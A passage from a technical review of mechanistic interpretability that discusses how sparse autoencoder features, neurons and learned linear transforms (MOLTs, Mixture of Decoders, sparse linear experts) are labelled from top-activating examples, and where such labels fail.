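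There is good evidence against that stronger claim when researchers know what the features should be. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) of a transformer that reads chess moves and has to keep track of the board. The researchers tested how well single SAE features classify facts about the position, and the best SAEs scored 0.48 on the trained model and 0.11 on a random one. When they used reliable features to rebuild the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

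A random baseline is useful but easy to misread. A trained model presumably has features for single words, and a random model will always match it on those. A tie in the average score means only that the score doesn't distinguish the two models. The baseline is more informative for a label that describes more than the presence of a word, such as "sarcasm" or "regret", because random models seem to have few features of that kind with good scores. It takes little compute for neurons, where a random direction in the same space is enough, but for SAE features it requires training another SAE.

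### Weaker activations with other meanings

Even when a component responds to the pattern in its top-activating examples, it may respond to other things too. The "buffer" feature, for example, is also active on "Buffy".

Paulo and Belrose give some idea of how much features differ in this respect. They sorted features into five groups by how accurately judges could pick out the intruder among their examples. In the best group, accuracy stayed high from the strongest activations down to the weakest. In the other groups it dropped more sharply. Part of this is true by construction, since a feature can't have a very high average if its weak examples are unclear. Still, it means that the strongest examples are a fair sample for some features and a poor one for others, and nobody can tell which by reading only those examples. (Among neurons, the decline outside the top activations is steeper.)

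Oikarinen and Weng give another reason to look at the whole range of activations. They cite two 2023 papers which found that labels based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate. They hope labels based on the whole range will be harder to manipulate, but they haven't shown this.

Sampling examples from the whole activation range can make a description too vague, as it did for the feature about leftovers, because one sentence has to cover all of them. One description is enough if the strong and weak examples share a meaning, but otherwise it seems better to describe them separately.

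### Sorting the examples of polysemantic neurons

Even a neuron's strongest examples may cover several meanings. If a neuron activates on both city names and chemical formulas, an explainer that has to write a single description will either describe only one of them or write something vague like "technical terms and names". *NeuronScope* tries to avoid this by writing one description per meaning.

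The procedure starts with top-activating passages from chat conversations and web pages. GPT-4o writes several long descriptions of what the passages have in common, then splits the descriptions into sentences that each state one condition. An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, a clustering algorithm groups them, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes a draft label. GPT-4o rewrites each draft up to five times, and after each round the procedure keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

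The researchers applied this to 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. One Llama neuron in layer 5 had three meanings: familiar words with altered spelling, letter strings that don't resemble any word, and unusual runs of vowels or consonants.

These counts probably overestimate polysemanticity. They cover the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well have more meanings than average. More importantly, the algorithm groups sentences GPT-4o wrote, not the passages themselves, so a wordy explainer can create extra meanings. Another neuron in layer 5 of Llama has three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for some institution, and town names worldwide. These look like one meaning at three levels of generality.

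The method can also lose a meaning. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, GPT-4o's first description was about words like "Calculate" and "Compute". The six entries in the final list are all about code symbols, comments and unfinished or faulty code, and none mentions calculation.

The scores also don't show that several labels are better than one. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every model and layer tested, for instance from 0.334 to 0.390 in layer 10 of Llama, but those tests compared *NeuronScope* with and without rewriting, using the same groups both times. *NeuronScope* compares its labels with the single labels from Choi and colleagues' method only in a few side-by-side examples.

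Clustering is still a sensible response to mixed examples. It would be more convincing if the groups contained the passages themselves rather than descriptions of them, so that readers could check them. Researchers can also group passages by which earlier components activated the neuron. No grouping method covers weaker activations unless the examples include them.

### Features that miss texts like their own examples

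Top-activating examples include only texts on which a feature is active, so they can lead readers to overestimate how consistently it activates on a topic. Even if all fifteen examples are about watermelons, the feature might be active on only a third of the texts that mention a watermelon.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. To measure it, they collected 15 examples for each feature from 2 million tokens of text, taking the ten strongest and drawing five more with a preference for strong activations. Each example was the active token with ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini read the examples and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. For the watermelon feature, one of these was about a woman who craved watermelon during her pregnancy.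 The sensitivity score is the share of the ten new texts on which the feature is active.

The writer never sees a label for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too broad. Leaving the label out also means that a bad one can't cause a low score.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

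Most of the new texts that failed to activate a feature were still good imitations of its real examples. In a blind check, annotators compared 62 of these texts with the feature's real examples and judged 79% indistinguishable from them, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature. The annotators could also recognise texts written for other features, rating all 16 as unrelated or only weakly related.

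One known cause is absorption. Suppose the word "short" has two properties, each with strength 1: it begins with S, and it is the word "short". An SAE could use one feature for each, with a total activation of 2. Or the "short" feature's decoder vector could include the direction for "begins with S", and the feature for S-words could stay inactive on this one word. The reconstruction is the same but the total activation is only 1, so the sparsity penalty is smaller. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S is inactive on "short". That feature's top examples are all S-words, so they don't show that it misses "short".

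Low sensitivity was more common in larger SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues also tested seven designs of smaller SAEs on two models, and in all seven, sensitivity fell as the number of features grew. The features of a larger SAE may therefore be more specific but less reliable detectors of what their examples suggest.

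The 82 features are 6% of those with clear examples, so clear examples are usually a fair guide for features that passed Tian and colleagues' filter. Only 2,061 of 10,000 features did. The filter removed features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often became inactive when the examples were cut to 21 tokens. The excluded features include rare ones and ones that depend on longer context, and their sensitivity is unknown.

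Testing on newly written text is probably the most useful remedy for incomplete patterns, because it can reveal a failure that reading the original examples would not. But the new texts stay close to the old ones, so a feature could score 1.0 and still be active on several unrelated things. Tian and colleagues note that the same test would work for neurons and transcoder features, though they did not try it on either.

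### Labels that fail in another language

New text can have the same meaning as the examples but a different form. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple rule converts between them, so the same sentence can appear in either script with no change in wording.

Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, along with reworded versions that native speakers had checked, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each sentence. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation shared 39% of the features active on either sentence, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. So some features seem to respond to meaning across languages.

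Karne then selected features that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version and had a Neuronpedia label that named a topic or meaning. A label such as "Olympic athletes" implies that the feature will be active on the same sentence in any form. The table shows how often the features were inactive.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original translation | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
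|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Even rewording an English sentence deactivated about 7% to 14% of the features. In layer 53, features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. One feature in layer 40, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

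The gap between English and Serbian comes partly from the study's design. Karne chose features because they were active on English and Russian, which lowers the miss rates for those two languages. Karne describes the differences from Serbian as upper bounds. Measuring only at the last token may also widen the gap, since a translation can end on a different word, and a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss.

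The comparison between the two scripts avoids most of these problems, because the selection favoured neither script and the words come in the same order in both. There was no clear difference in layer 16, but by layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text that were most common in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages, against more than 40% for English, and most written Serbian is in Latin script. The study doesn't test this explanation directly.

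The features themselves fail here, and their labels don't show it. Karne got almost the same results without the filter for labels about meaning, and a manual check found that the labels mostly fit their own top examples. "Olympic athletes" is a good summary of passages in well-represented languages, but it reads as if it applied to all languages.

Karne proposes drawing top-activating examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond differently to equivalent sentences, but leaves both for later work. Adding Serbian text to the corpus might not be enough to get examples from several languages. If a feature is more active on English, English passages will still fill the top of the list, just as one corpus could fill a top ten pooled across corpora in BERT. The explainer would need the strongest examples from each language separately, including languages where the feature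 is barely active.

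## What is a learned linear transform, and what do its examples show?

A learned linear transform is a matrix with a gate that switches it on for only some inputs. In July 2025, Lindsey and colleagues proposed replacing an MLP layer with thousands of these transforms, only a few of which are active on any one token. They call the result a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) and present it as preliminary work. They found that top-activating examples were about as clear for transforms as for features. However, the examples don't show a transform's matrix, which contains nearly all of its parameters.

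### From lookup tables to operations

Lindsey and colleagues had been using transcoders to trace how a model reaches its answers. Their main complaint is that a transcoder breaks a computation into many narrow pieces. For example, it represented addition as a lookup table, with features for single sums such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)", meaning a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. A full table needs 55 features for the last digit alone, one for each unordered pair of digits.

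The model may use a simpler method. Suppose it arranges the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that 6 sits at 216 degrees. Adding 9 then means turning by 324 degrees, which takes 6 to 540 degrees. That is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 sits. The same turn correctly takes 2 to 1 and 7 to 6. A matrix can perform a turn, so ten transforms, one for each digit to be added, could replace the 55 features. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use a rotation to explain the appeal of MOLTs. They argue that some tasks are easier to describe as operations like "add 3" than as lists of features.

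There is some evidence that models treat numbers geometrically. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026) that traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. These neurons fall into groups with different periods, as one would expect if numbers lay on circles. But Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same structure in three open-source transcoders and found that most of the features that wrote to the relevant part of the output were near-copies of those 28 neurons. Removing the near-copies' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So a transcoder doesn't always turn addition into a lookup table, and the example that motivated MOLTs may not be typical.

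Lindsey and colleagues expect that a transcoder large enough to capture everything in a model's layer would need an astronomical number of features, and far more parameters than the model has. They also object that a transcoder feature stands for both a property of the text and a step in the computation. In their scheme, SAE features describe the properties, and transforms describe how a layer turns some properties into others.

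### The gate and the matrix

A MOLT computes

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

where x is the layer's input and the sum runs over all transforms t. The factor φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) is the gate. It has the same form as a feature's activation, with a learned vector eₜ, a threshold bₜ and a nonlinear function φ such as ReLU. The rest of the formula, Uₜ Vₜ x, is the matrix applied to the input.

The matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, Uₜ Vₜ, to save parameters. Vₜ reduces the input to r numbers, and Uₜ expands them back to full length, so the product has rank at most r. For vectors with 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2, a full matrix has about 590,000 parameters, while a rank-32 matrix built this way has about 49,000.

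The training target is the same as for a transcoder. Training also penalises activity, and the penalty for each transform is

‖Uₜ Vₜ‖_F × φ(eₜ · x − bₜ)

or a version of this that uses the tanh function and levels off at high values. The first factor is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. Without it, training could halve every gate and double every matrix. The output would stay the same and the penalty would fall by half, although just as many transforms would be active.

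Researchers also have to choose the ranks. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, Lindsey and colleagues got their best results with a mixture:

| Rank | Number of transforms |
|---|---|
| 512 | N |
| 256 | 2N |
| 128 | 4N |
| 64 | 8N |
| 32 | 16N |

Each time the rank halves, the number of transforms doubles, so the transforms at each rank together take up about a fifth of the parameters. A larger MOLT has a larger N and the same proportions. This mixture of ranks did better than transforms of equal rank with the same total number of parameters, though the options were not fully explored.

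A transform of rank r has about as many parameters as r transcoder features. The average rank in this mixture is about 83, so a MOLT with as many parameters as a million-feature transcoder has about 12,000 transforms. This leaves far fewer sets of examples to read, but each transform's matrix still needs an explanation.

### A transform in two dimensions

An example with a two-entry input, (x₁, x₂), shows what the matrix adds. The transform's gate is max(0, x₁ − 1), and its matrix swaps the two entries. For comparison, a transcoder feature has the same function as its activation, and its decoder vector is (1, 2).

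| Input | Gate or activation | Transform adds | Feature adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1.5) | 1 | (1.5, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (2.1, 0) | 1.1 | (0, 2.31) | (1.1, 2.2) |

On the input (2, 1), the two components add the same vector. Raising x₂ to 1.5 doesn't change the gate, which depends only on x₁, so the feature still adds that vector, but the transform adds a different one. A transcoder would need additional features to reproduce this difference.

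The third input has the highest gate, so it would come first in a list of the transform's top-activating examples. But the transform adds a vector of length 2.31 there, which is shorter than the vector of length 2.5 it adds on (2, 1.5). This can't happen with a feature, because a feature adds a vector whose length is proportional to its activation. A transform's top-activating examples are therefore the passages that best meet its condition, and it may affect the layer's output more on other passages.

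The case also shows why one transform can match more of a layer's Jacobian than one feature can. At (2, 1), the transform's Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (3, 0), so its rank is 2. The feature's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), so its rank is 1. In the mixture above, one active transform can contribute a rank of up to 512.

### Reconstruction, compute and Jacobians

Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same number of parameters for both. At a given L0, the MOLTs reproduced the layer's output with a much smaller squared error. Even the smallest MOLTs had a better combination of error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Each fourfold increase in compute doubled both the parameters and the training steps, so the largest transcoders, with about 10 million features, had 32 times as many parameters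 and training steps as the smallest MOLTs. Unlike the MOLTs, the transcoders also seemed to stop improving as they grew, although Lindsey and colleagues say that poor tuning of the transcoders could explain this.

The saving in compute is impressive, but comparing at equal L0 favors MOLTs more than it appears to. L0 counts a transform of rank 512 as one active component, the same as a feature that adds a single fixed vector. If ten transforms of average rank are active on a token, they use about as many parameters as 830 active features. Matching the total number of parameters doesn't correct for this. L0 is a useful measure of how many conditions a reader has to look up, but it gives little information about how much computation those conditions switch on.

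The Jacobian results come from a different model, the 18-layer one from Anthropic's circuit-tracing work. Lindsey and colleagues hadn't yet run this test on Haiku. Averaged over many data points, the cosine similarity with the layer's Jacobian was substantially higher for MOLTs than for transcoders at the same L0. This similarity fell as transcoders got larger, but was more stable for MOLTs.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows one way transcoders can fail this test. A transcoder can memorise an input that occurs often in its training data, even if the layer it imitates doesn't treat that input specially. The transcoder's Jacobian at that input then differs from the layer's. Olah doesn't expect even a good replacement to match the layer's Jacobian perfectly, since superposition probably blurs it.

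Transcoders have plenty of room to improve on this measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found a similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder and its layer in Gemma 3 4B. Still, part of the advantage of MOLTs comes from their design, since L0 limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian but not the rank of a MOLT's. A higher rank allows a close match, but only if training finds the right matrices. Even a good match on average doesn't show that any single transform corresponds to something the layer does.

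### What the examples showed

Lindsey and colleagues examined when transforms are active using the standard method of highlighting the text that activates them. They found that transforms look much like features. Transforms in earlier layers select for token-level information, and those in middle and later layers for more abstract information about the context.

This observation is qualitative and is best read as the impression of people who have looked at many features. Lindsey and colleagues give no counts of token-level and contextual transforms and no interpretability scores by layer. They also don't say how they told the two kinds apart, even though a gate can depend on both the token and its context. The observation needs the kind of measurement that other researchers have made for neurons and SAE features.

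Heap and colleagues found clear features for single words even in networks with random weights, so single-word transforms would be unsurprising whatever the model had learned. Contextual transforms in later layers would be better evidence that a MOLT has picked out something the model learned.

High-rank transforms tended to be active more often than low-rank ones. One was active on full stops and another on Spanish text. Lindsey and colleagues judged these common conditions to be about as interpretable as those of rarer transforms and of transcoder features, even though a component that is active on a large share of all text might well have no clear condition.

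It makes sense that common conditions go with large matrices. The vectors at full stops have little in common apart from the full stop, because each also carries information about the sentence that just ended. Unlike a feature that adds one fixed vector at every full stop, a matrix can use these differences, and the higher its rank, the more of them it can treat separately.

The same variety makes the examples less informative. For example, the Spanish transform's matrix might map the text's topic to directions that the model uses for all languages, or it might combine evidence about whether the next adjective should be masculine or feminine. With the same gate, both versions would have the same top-activating examples, and readers would describe both as "text in Spanish".

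### Pairing the features before and after a layer

To find out what the matrices do, Lindsey and colleagues first tried to describe each one as a list of conversions from one feature to another. They trained one SAE on the residual stream just before the MOLT layer and another on the residual stream just after it. For each transform, they then looked for the pairs of features that it connects most strongly. The strength of a connection is

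e · (U V d)

where d is the direction of a source feature before the layer and e is the encoder vector of a target feature after it. The transform's matrix turns d into a new vector, and the dot product measures how much that vector excites the target feature.

This works well for the swapping matrix from the small case. The matrix turns a source feature with direction (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the feature's connection has strength 1 to a target feature with encoder vector (0, 1) and strength 0 to one with encoder vector (1, 0). A reader could see from this list that the matrix turns the first property into the second.

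In a real model the lists were difficult to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to interference weights, which are connections that appear in the computed weights but do nothing useful. They arise because feature directions aren't exactly at right angles. In the small case, a third target feature with encoder vector (0.8, 0.6) and no connection in meaning to the source would still have a strength of 0.6. Two SAEs with 100,000 features each have 10 billion possible pairs for every transform, so even if such connections are rare, they could fill the top of the list.

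Ranking the pairs by strength doesn't solve this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference weights a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than its behaviour on one example. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. It found helpful and harmful connections across the whole range of strengths. A list of the strongest connections can therefore omit some that help the model and include some that harm it.

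### What attribution graphs added

Lindsey and colleagues had more success when they looked at one prompt at a time using attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the model's answer. Olah and his co-authors say they studied these graphs mainly to avoid interference weights.

A little algebra shows why this helps. Suppose the SAE before the layer describes the input as a sum of active features, x ≈ Σₛ aₛ dₛ, where aₛ is the activation of feature s and dₛ its direction. Putting this into the MOLT formula, with gₜ for the gate of transform t, gives

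f(x) ≈ Σₜ Σₛ gₜ aₛ (Uₜ Vₜ dₛ)

Each term belongs to one transform and one source feature. Its effect on a target feature is the connection strength multiplied by the transform's gate gₜ and the source feature's activation aₛ, so it is zero unless both are active. The Spanish transform may have a strong connection from a Python code feature, but its gate is off on an English prompt about Python, so the connection has no effect there.

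Transcoder features can be nodes in an attribution graph because each has a fixed output direction. Transforms have no fixed output direction, so Lindsey and colleagues used them to label the edges, showing which transforms carried the influence from one feature to another. In some of these graphs, the researchers could interpret the computations that the transforms performed.

Other edges stayed unclear, many because they ran through transforms that select for key words such as "is" or "Assistant". The examples for these transforms are very clear, since they all highlight the same word. But knowing that a transform is active on "is" does little to explain why one feature activated another there. A model may do many different things at such a token, and the same gate can let all of them through.

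Other transforms were clear but seemed redundant. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, whose label repeats what the source feature already shows. A more informative transform would be active when the text calls for a capital city, and its matrix would take France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. The France transform could instead be just one entry in a lookup table, which MOLTs were supposed to avoid.

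Lindsey and colleagues suggest another use for the algebra above but haven't tried it. An SAE never describes a vector completely, and the part it misses may include concepts too rare to have their own features. Some of these could be combinations of a common feature with a common transform. For example, an SAE might have no feature for Spanish text about weddings, but its error on such text could consist largely of the "wedding" feature passed through the Spanish transform.

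They conclude that MOLTs are promising but that it is too early to prefer them to transcoders outright, partly because graphs with labelled edges are harder to work with. Barez and colleagues also say the method's main limitation is that the matrices are hard to analyse.

### Has anyone replicated the results?

There seems to be no independent replication so far. The index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists no further post devoted to MOLTs up to November 2025, and the survey by Barez and colleagues, published a year after that index, relies only on the original post. Goreg12345's *Crosslayer Transcoder*, an open-source library for training replacement layers, supports MOLTs but reports no results for them. The library is at an early stage of development, but other researchers could use it to train a MOLT on an open model without writing the code from scratch.

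The gap matters most for the claims about examples. Reconstruction error and Jacobian agreement are at least numbers measured against a baseline, but the claim that transforms are as interpretable as features rests on one team's judgement, using models that outsiders can't inspect. Testing that claim on an open model would take little effort, because the detection and intruder tests need only passages and gate values.

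### Mixture of Decoders

The nearest thing to independent support comes from a similar design that another group developed at about the same time. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replace an MLP layer with a Mixture of Decoders (MxD):

y = Σₙ aₙ Wₙᵀ z

Here z is the list of hidden-unit activations in an ordinary MLP layer of the original width, nearly all of which can be active at once. Each of the N matrices Wₙ is called an expert, and aₙ is its gate. Only the experts with the K highest gates contribute. The main difference from a MOLT is that Lindsey and colleagues keep their matrices small by limiting the rank, while Oldfield and colleagues allow full rank and save parameters by making the experts share most of their content.

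They do this by setting Wₙ = D diag(cₙ). The matrix D is the same for every expert, and cₙ is a list of scaling factors, one for each entry of the output. If none of these factors is zero, multiplying by diag(cₙ) doesn't change the rank, so every expert has the same rank as D. A transcoder with K active features, by contrast, can only output combinations of K decoder vectors. Sharing D also saves parameters. For the smallest GPT-2, Oldfield and colleagues used 21,490 experts. Stored separately, their matrices would have about 51 billion parameters, but D and all the scaling factors together have about 19 million.

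The price of the saving becomes visible when the formula is rearranged, as Oldfield and colleagues do to speed up the computation:

y = (Σₙ aₙ cₙ) ∗ (Dᵀ z)

The symbol ∗ means multiplication entry by entry. The layer computes one shared vector, Dᵀ z, and the experts only rescale its entries. If the shared vector is (3, 2) and the only active expert has a gate of 1 and scaling factors (2, 0.5), the output is (6, 1). No choice of factors lets an expert move the first entry into the second place, as the swapping transform does. The experts' transforms can therefore have full rank and still differ only in how they scale the shared vector's entries.

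An expert's scaling factors are a single vector, which is easier to inspect than a matrix. But they act on the output of a dense layer, where thousands of hidden units may be active at once, and the expert's top-activating examples give no information about that layer.

Oldfield and colleagues tested the design by training 108 sparse layers across four models, the largest of which was Llama 3.2 3B. With the same number of parameters, MxDs had a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders, including skip transcoders, which add one matrix that is always on. This agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues found for MOLTs, so the benefit of gated matrices for reconstruction doesn't seem to depend on one team's choices.

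MxDs were competitive with the best existing methods on 34 probing and steering tasks, but not clearly better. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few components are enough to tell whether a text has a known property. In steering, researchers turn a component up and check how the model's output changes. Gating whole matrices, it seems, can improve reconstruction without making the gates less specialised.

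Lindsey and colleagues learned of this work only when they published their own. They suspect that limiting the rank encourages transforms with narrower, more interpretable roles. Comparing the top-activating examples of both designs on the same model would test this directly.

### Sparsely gated linear experts

Matrices can also be made as small as possible. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, builds layers from units whose matrices have rank 1:

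y = Σᵢ gᵢ (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each unit multiplies its gate gᵢ by a dot product with the input and writes the result along a fixed direction vᵢ. The gated neurons in models like Llama are similar in that they also multiply a gate by a dot product. Here, however, a separate gating network chooses the active units, with only eight active at a time in each of several parallel channels. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the layer's parameters.

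Higher-rank transforms differ from features in that the direction they write depends on the input. A rank-1 unit lacks this property because vᵢ is fixed, so the input can flip the direction it writes but not otherwise change it. For any one token, however, the active units together form a matrix, which Schug calls a circuit. Two tokens with the same gate values pass through the same matrix.

Schug's layers also differ from MOLTs and MxDs in being part of the model from the start. They don't imitate an existing layer, so they don't have to be faithful to one, but they can't be used to study a model that already exists. Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that, at equal compute, the new layers were competitive with both dense layers and larger experts. Adding nonlinear functions inside the units made the models worse. In a test with 1.2-billion-parameter models, perplexity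 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 18.2 without such a function and between 20.6 and 21.1 with one. The gating network's choice of units seems to provide all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

To interpret the circuits, Schug used a variant of top-activating examples. The method takes a token in a new text and finds other tokens with the most similar gate values, rather than ranking passages by the activity of a single unit. This shows which tokens the layer processes in the same way, even if none of the active units has a clear meaning by itself.

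The test model was very small, with four layers, and was trained on short stories for young children. In the third layer, the ten nearest neighbours of "dog" in "big dog named Max" were four other uses of "dog", five words for other animals, and "robot". The neighbours of "Max" were mostly other names. The nearest neighbours of "wore" were much further away and had no obvious connection to it.

Schug also plotted the gate values in all four layers for the 100 most frequent tokens in 128 new stories. In the second layer, punctuation marks, forms of "to be", names and pronouns formed separate groups, with the pronouns close to the names. After that layer, names and pronouns passed through similar circuits, which suggests that the layers responded to a word's role in the sentence as well as to the word itself. Interventions on the circuits affected the model's recall of facts. The case study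 is small, but it examines the gate and the matrix together.

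## Do early layers respond to single tokens and later layers to context?

Layers mostly follow this trend up to about the middle of the network. Components in early layers tend to be active on a particular token or short phrase, while those in middle layers tend to depend on more of the text. This agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues observed for transforms. The trend doesn't simply continue in the last layers, because many of their components relate to the next token. How strong the trend looks also depends a lot on the measure and, for features, on the SAE.

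### Ways to measure the difference

The simplest method is to have people read a component's top-activating examples and decide whether they share a word or a topic. Researchers can also delete the token where the component is most active and check whether the token before it still activates the component. Or they can compute how much of the activation falls on a single token, as Heap and colleagues did with entropy.

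The automatic tests don't always agree, as three invented components show:

| The component is active on | Share of activation on one token | After deleting that token | After deleting the text before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", in any text | all | inactive | still active |
| "bank", in texts about rivers | all | inactive | inactive |
| any word, in texts about rivers | small | still active | inactive |

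Researchers have to keep the token and remove the text before it to tell whether a detector responds to "bank" in any text or only in texts about rivers.

### Labels for 160 neurons

The best-known evidence comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which predates SAEs for language models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained only on Wikipedia articles. They randomly picked 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, 160 in all.

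The researchers ran the model on every sentence of its training data and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. Later text can't affect a token's activation, so each example was a sentence cut off after that token. For each neuron, they kept the 25 examples with the highest activations. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and classified each as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic). One example could show both kinds.

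These are some of the neurons and their patterns:

- In layer 1, a neuron is active on the word "substitutes", both for football players and for replacements in general.
- In layer 6, a neuron is active on "base" or "bases" in military texts, which counts as shallow and semantic.
- In layer 13, a neuron is active in the middle of a time range, as in "between 3 pm and 7".
- In layer 16, a neuron is active in sentences about television shows, on words as different as "the" and "archived".

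A neuron in layer 5 follows a shallow pattern closely. Of its 25 examples, 21 end in "press". In some of them a player has to press a button, in others somebody talks to the press, and one is about a wrestling move called the Gorilla press. Only four examples relate to news, and three neither relate to news nor end in "press".

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16.

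Three matches out of 25 is a lenient threshold, and only one person labelled each neuron. As Geva and colleagues argue, three matches would be unlikely among sentences drawn at random, but Bolukbasi and colleagues later showed that the top sentences for a random direction share patterns too. The threshold was the same in every layer, so it doesn't explain why the kind of pattern changed. However, if late layers give texts on the same topic similar vectors, the top sentences for a random direction in layer 16 might also share a topic. The trend would then reflect the vectors in each layer, not specifically its neurons. Geva and colleagues didn't test random directions, so their study can't rule this out.

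In a second experiment, which needed no human judgement, the team took the top 50 examples for each of 100 neurons per layer and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, and the effect was smaller in the upper layers. This supports the labels, although the test can't distinguish a neuron that responds to a word from one that responds to that word only in a certain context.

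### Agreement with the next token

Geva and colleagues also studied the neurons' outputs. They multiplied each neuron's output direction by the matrix the model uses to score next tokens, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then compared the highest-scoring token with the token that came next in the example that activated the neuron most strongly.

In layers 1 to 10, a neuron's predicted token almost never matched the token that followed its top-activating example. From layer 11 on, the share of neurons with a match rose quickly, to 3.5%. Random guessing would match about 0.0004% of the time, because the vocabulary has about 270,000 tokens. The test is strict, since it uses only one example and one predicted token per neuron.

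For some late neurons, the favoured token matches the next token far more often. Of the 100 neurons whose output directions favoured one token most strongly, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. One in layer 15 favours "part", which came next in 92% of its top 50 examples, such as "owing in large". Another neuron favours "line", and its examples include "one ship of the". But for 54 of the 100, the favoured token did not come next in any of the top 50 examples.

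Neurons in lower layers may still be related to the next token despite the near-zero agreement there. The method assumes that every layer represents tokens the same way the final layer does, and Geva and colleagues say this may be false for early layers.

Late neurons of this kind are hard to classify by sorting their examples into tokens and topics. The examples of the "part" neuron share the word after the active token. A reader who looks only at the highlighted token and the text before it may miss this.

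### How well does the token alone predict a neuron?

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, measured the trend in a small six-layer model. They took 20 top-activating passages for each neuron and used ten of them to build a lookup table, which lists the highest activation seen on each token and ignores context. They then used the table to predict where the neuron would be strongly active (at half its maximum activation or more) in the other ten passages.

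| Layer | Precision of the table | Recall of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Recall falls only a little in later layers, and even in the last layer, most of the tokens that strongly activate a neuron in new passages had already done so in the old ones. Precision falls by more than half, because the same tokens increasingly occur without activating the neuron. One possible reason is that later neurons still prefer certain tokens but also need the right context. Another is that they are active on so many tokens that the table fills with common words. These numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the token alone clearly predicts activation less well in later layers.

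Even in layer 0 the precision is only 0.45, so neurons there are far from pure word detectors, as expected if attention runs before the MLP.

Foote and colleagues also kept the token and cut more and more of the text before it, averaging the results over 100 neurons in each layer. Neurons in later layers needed much more text to reach their usual activation. One neuron in layer 4 becomes more active with each earlier occurrence of "idae", an ending found in scientific names such as "Gekkonidae", the family of geckos.

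### Counting single-token features

For SAE features, the largest count so far covers 3.9 million features from six models. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features that are active on one word and its variants, such as "climb" and "climbed". They started from each feature's 20 top-activating tokens and computed two numbers:

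gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

purity = (slots taken by the most common word) / 20

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations in the list. A feature counts as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token begins a new word.

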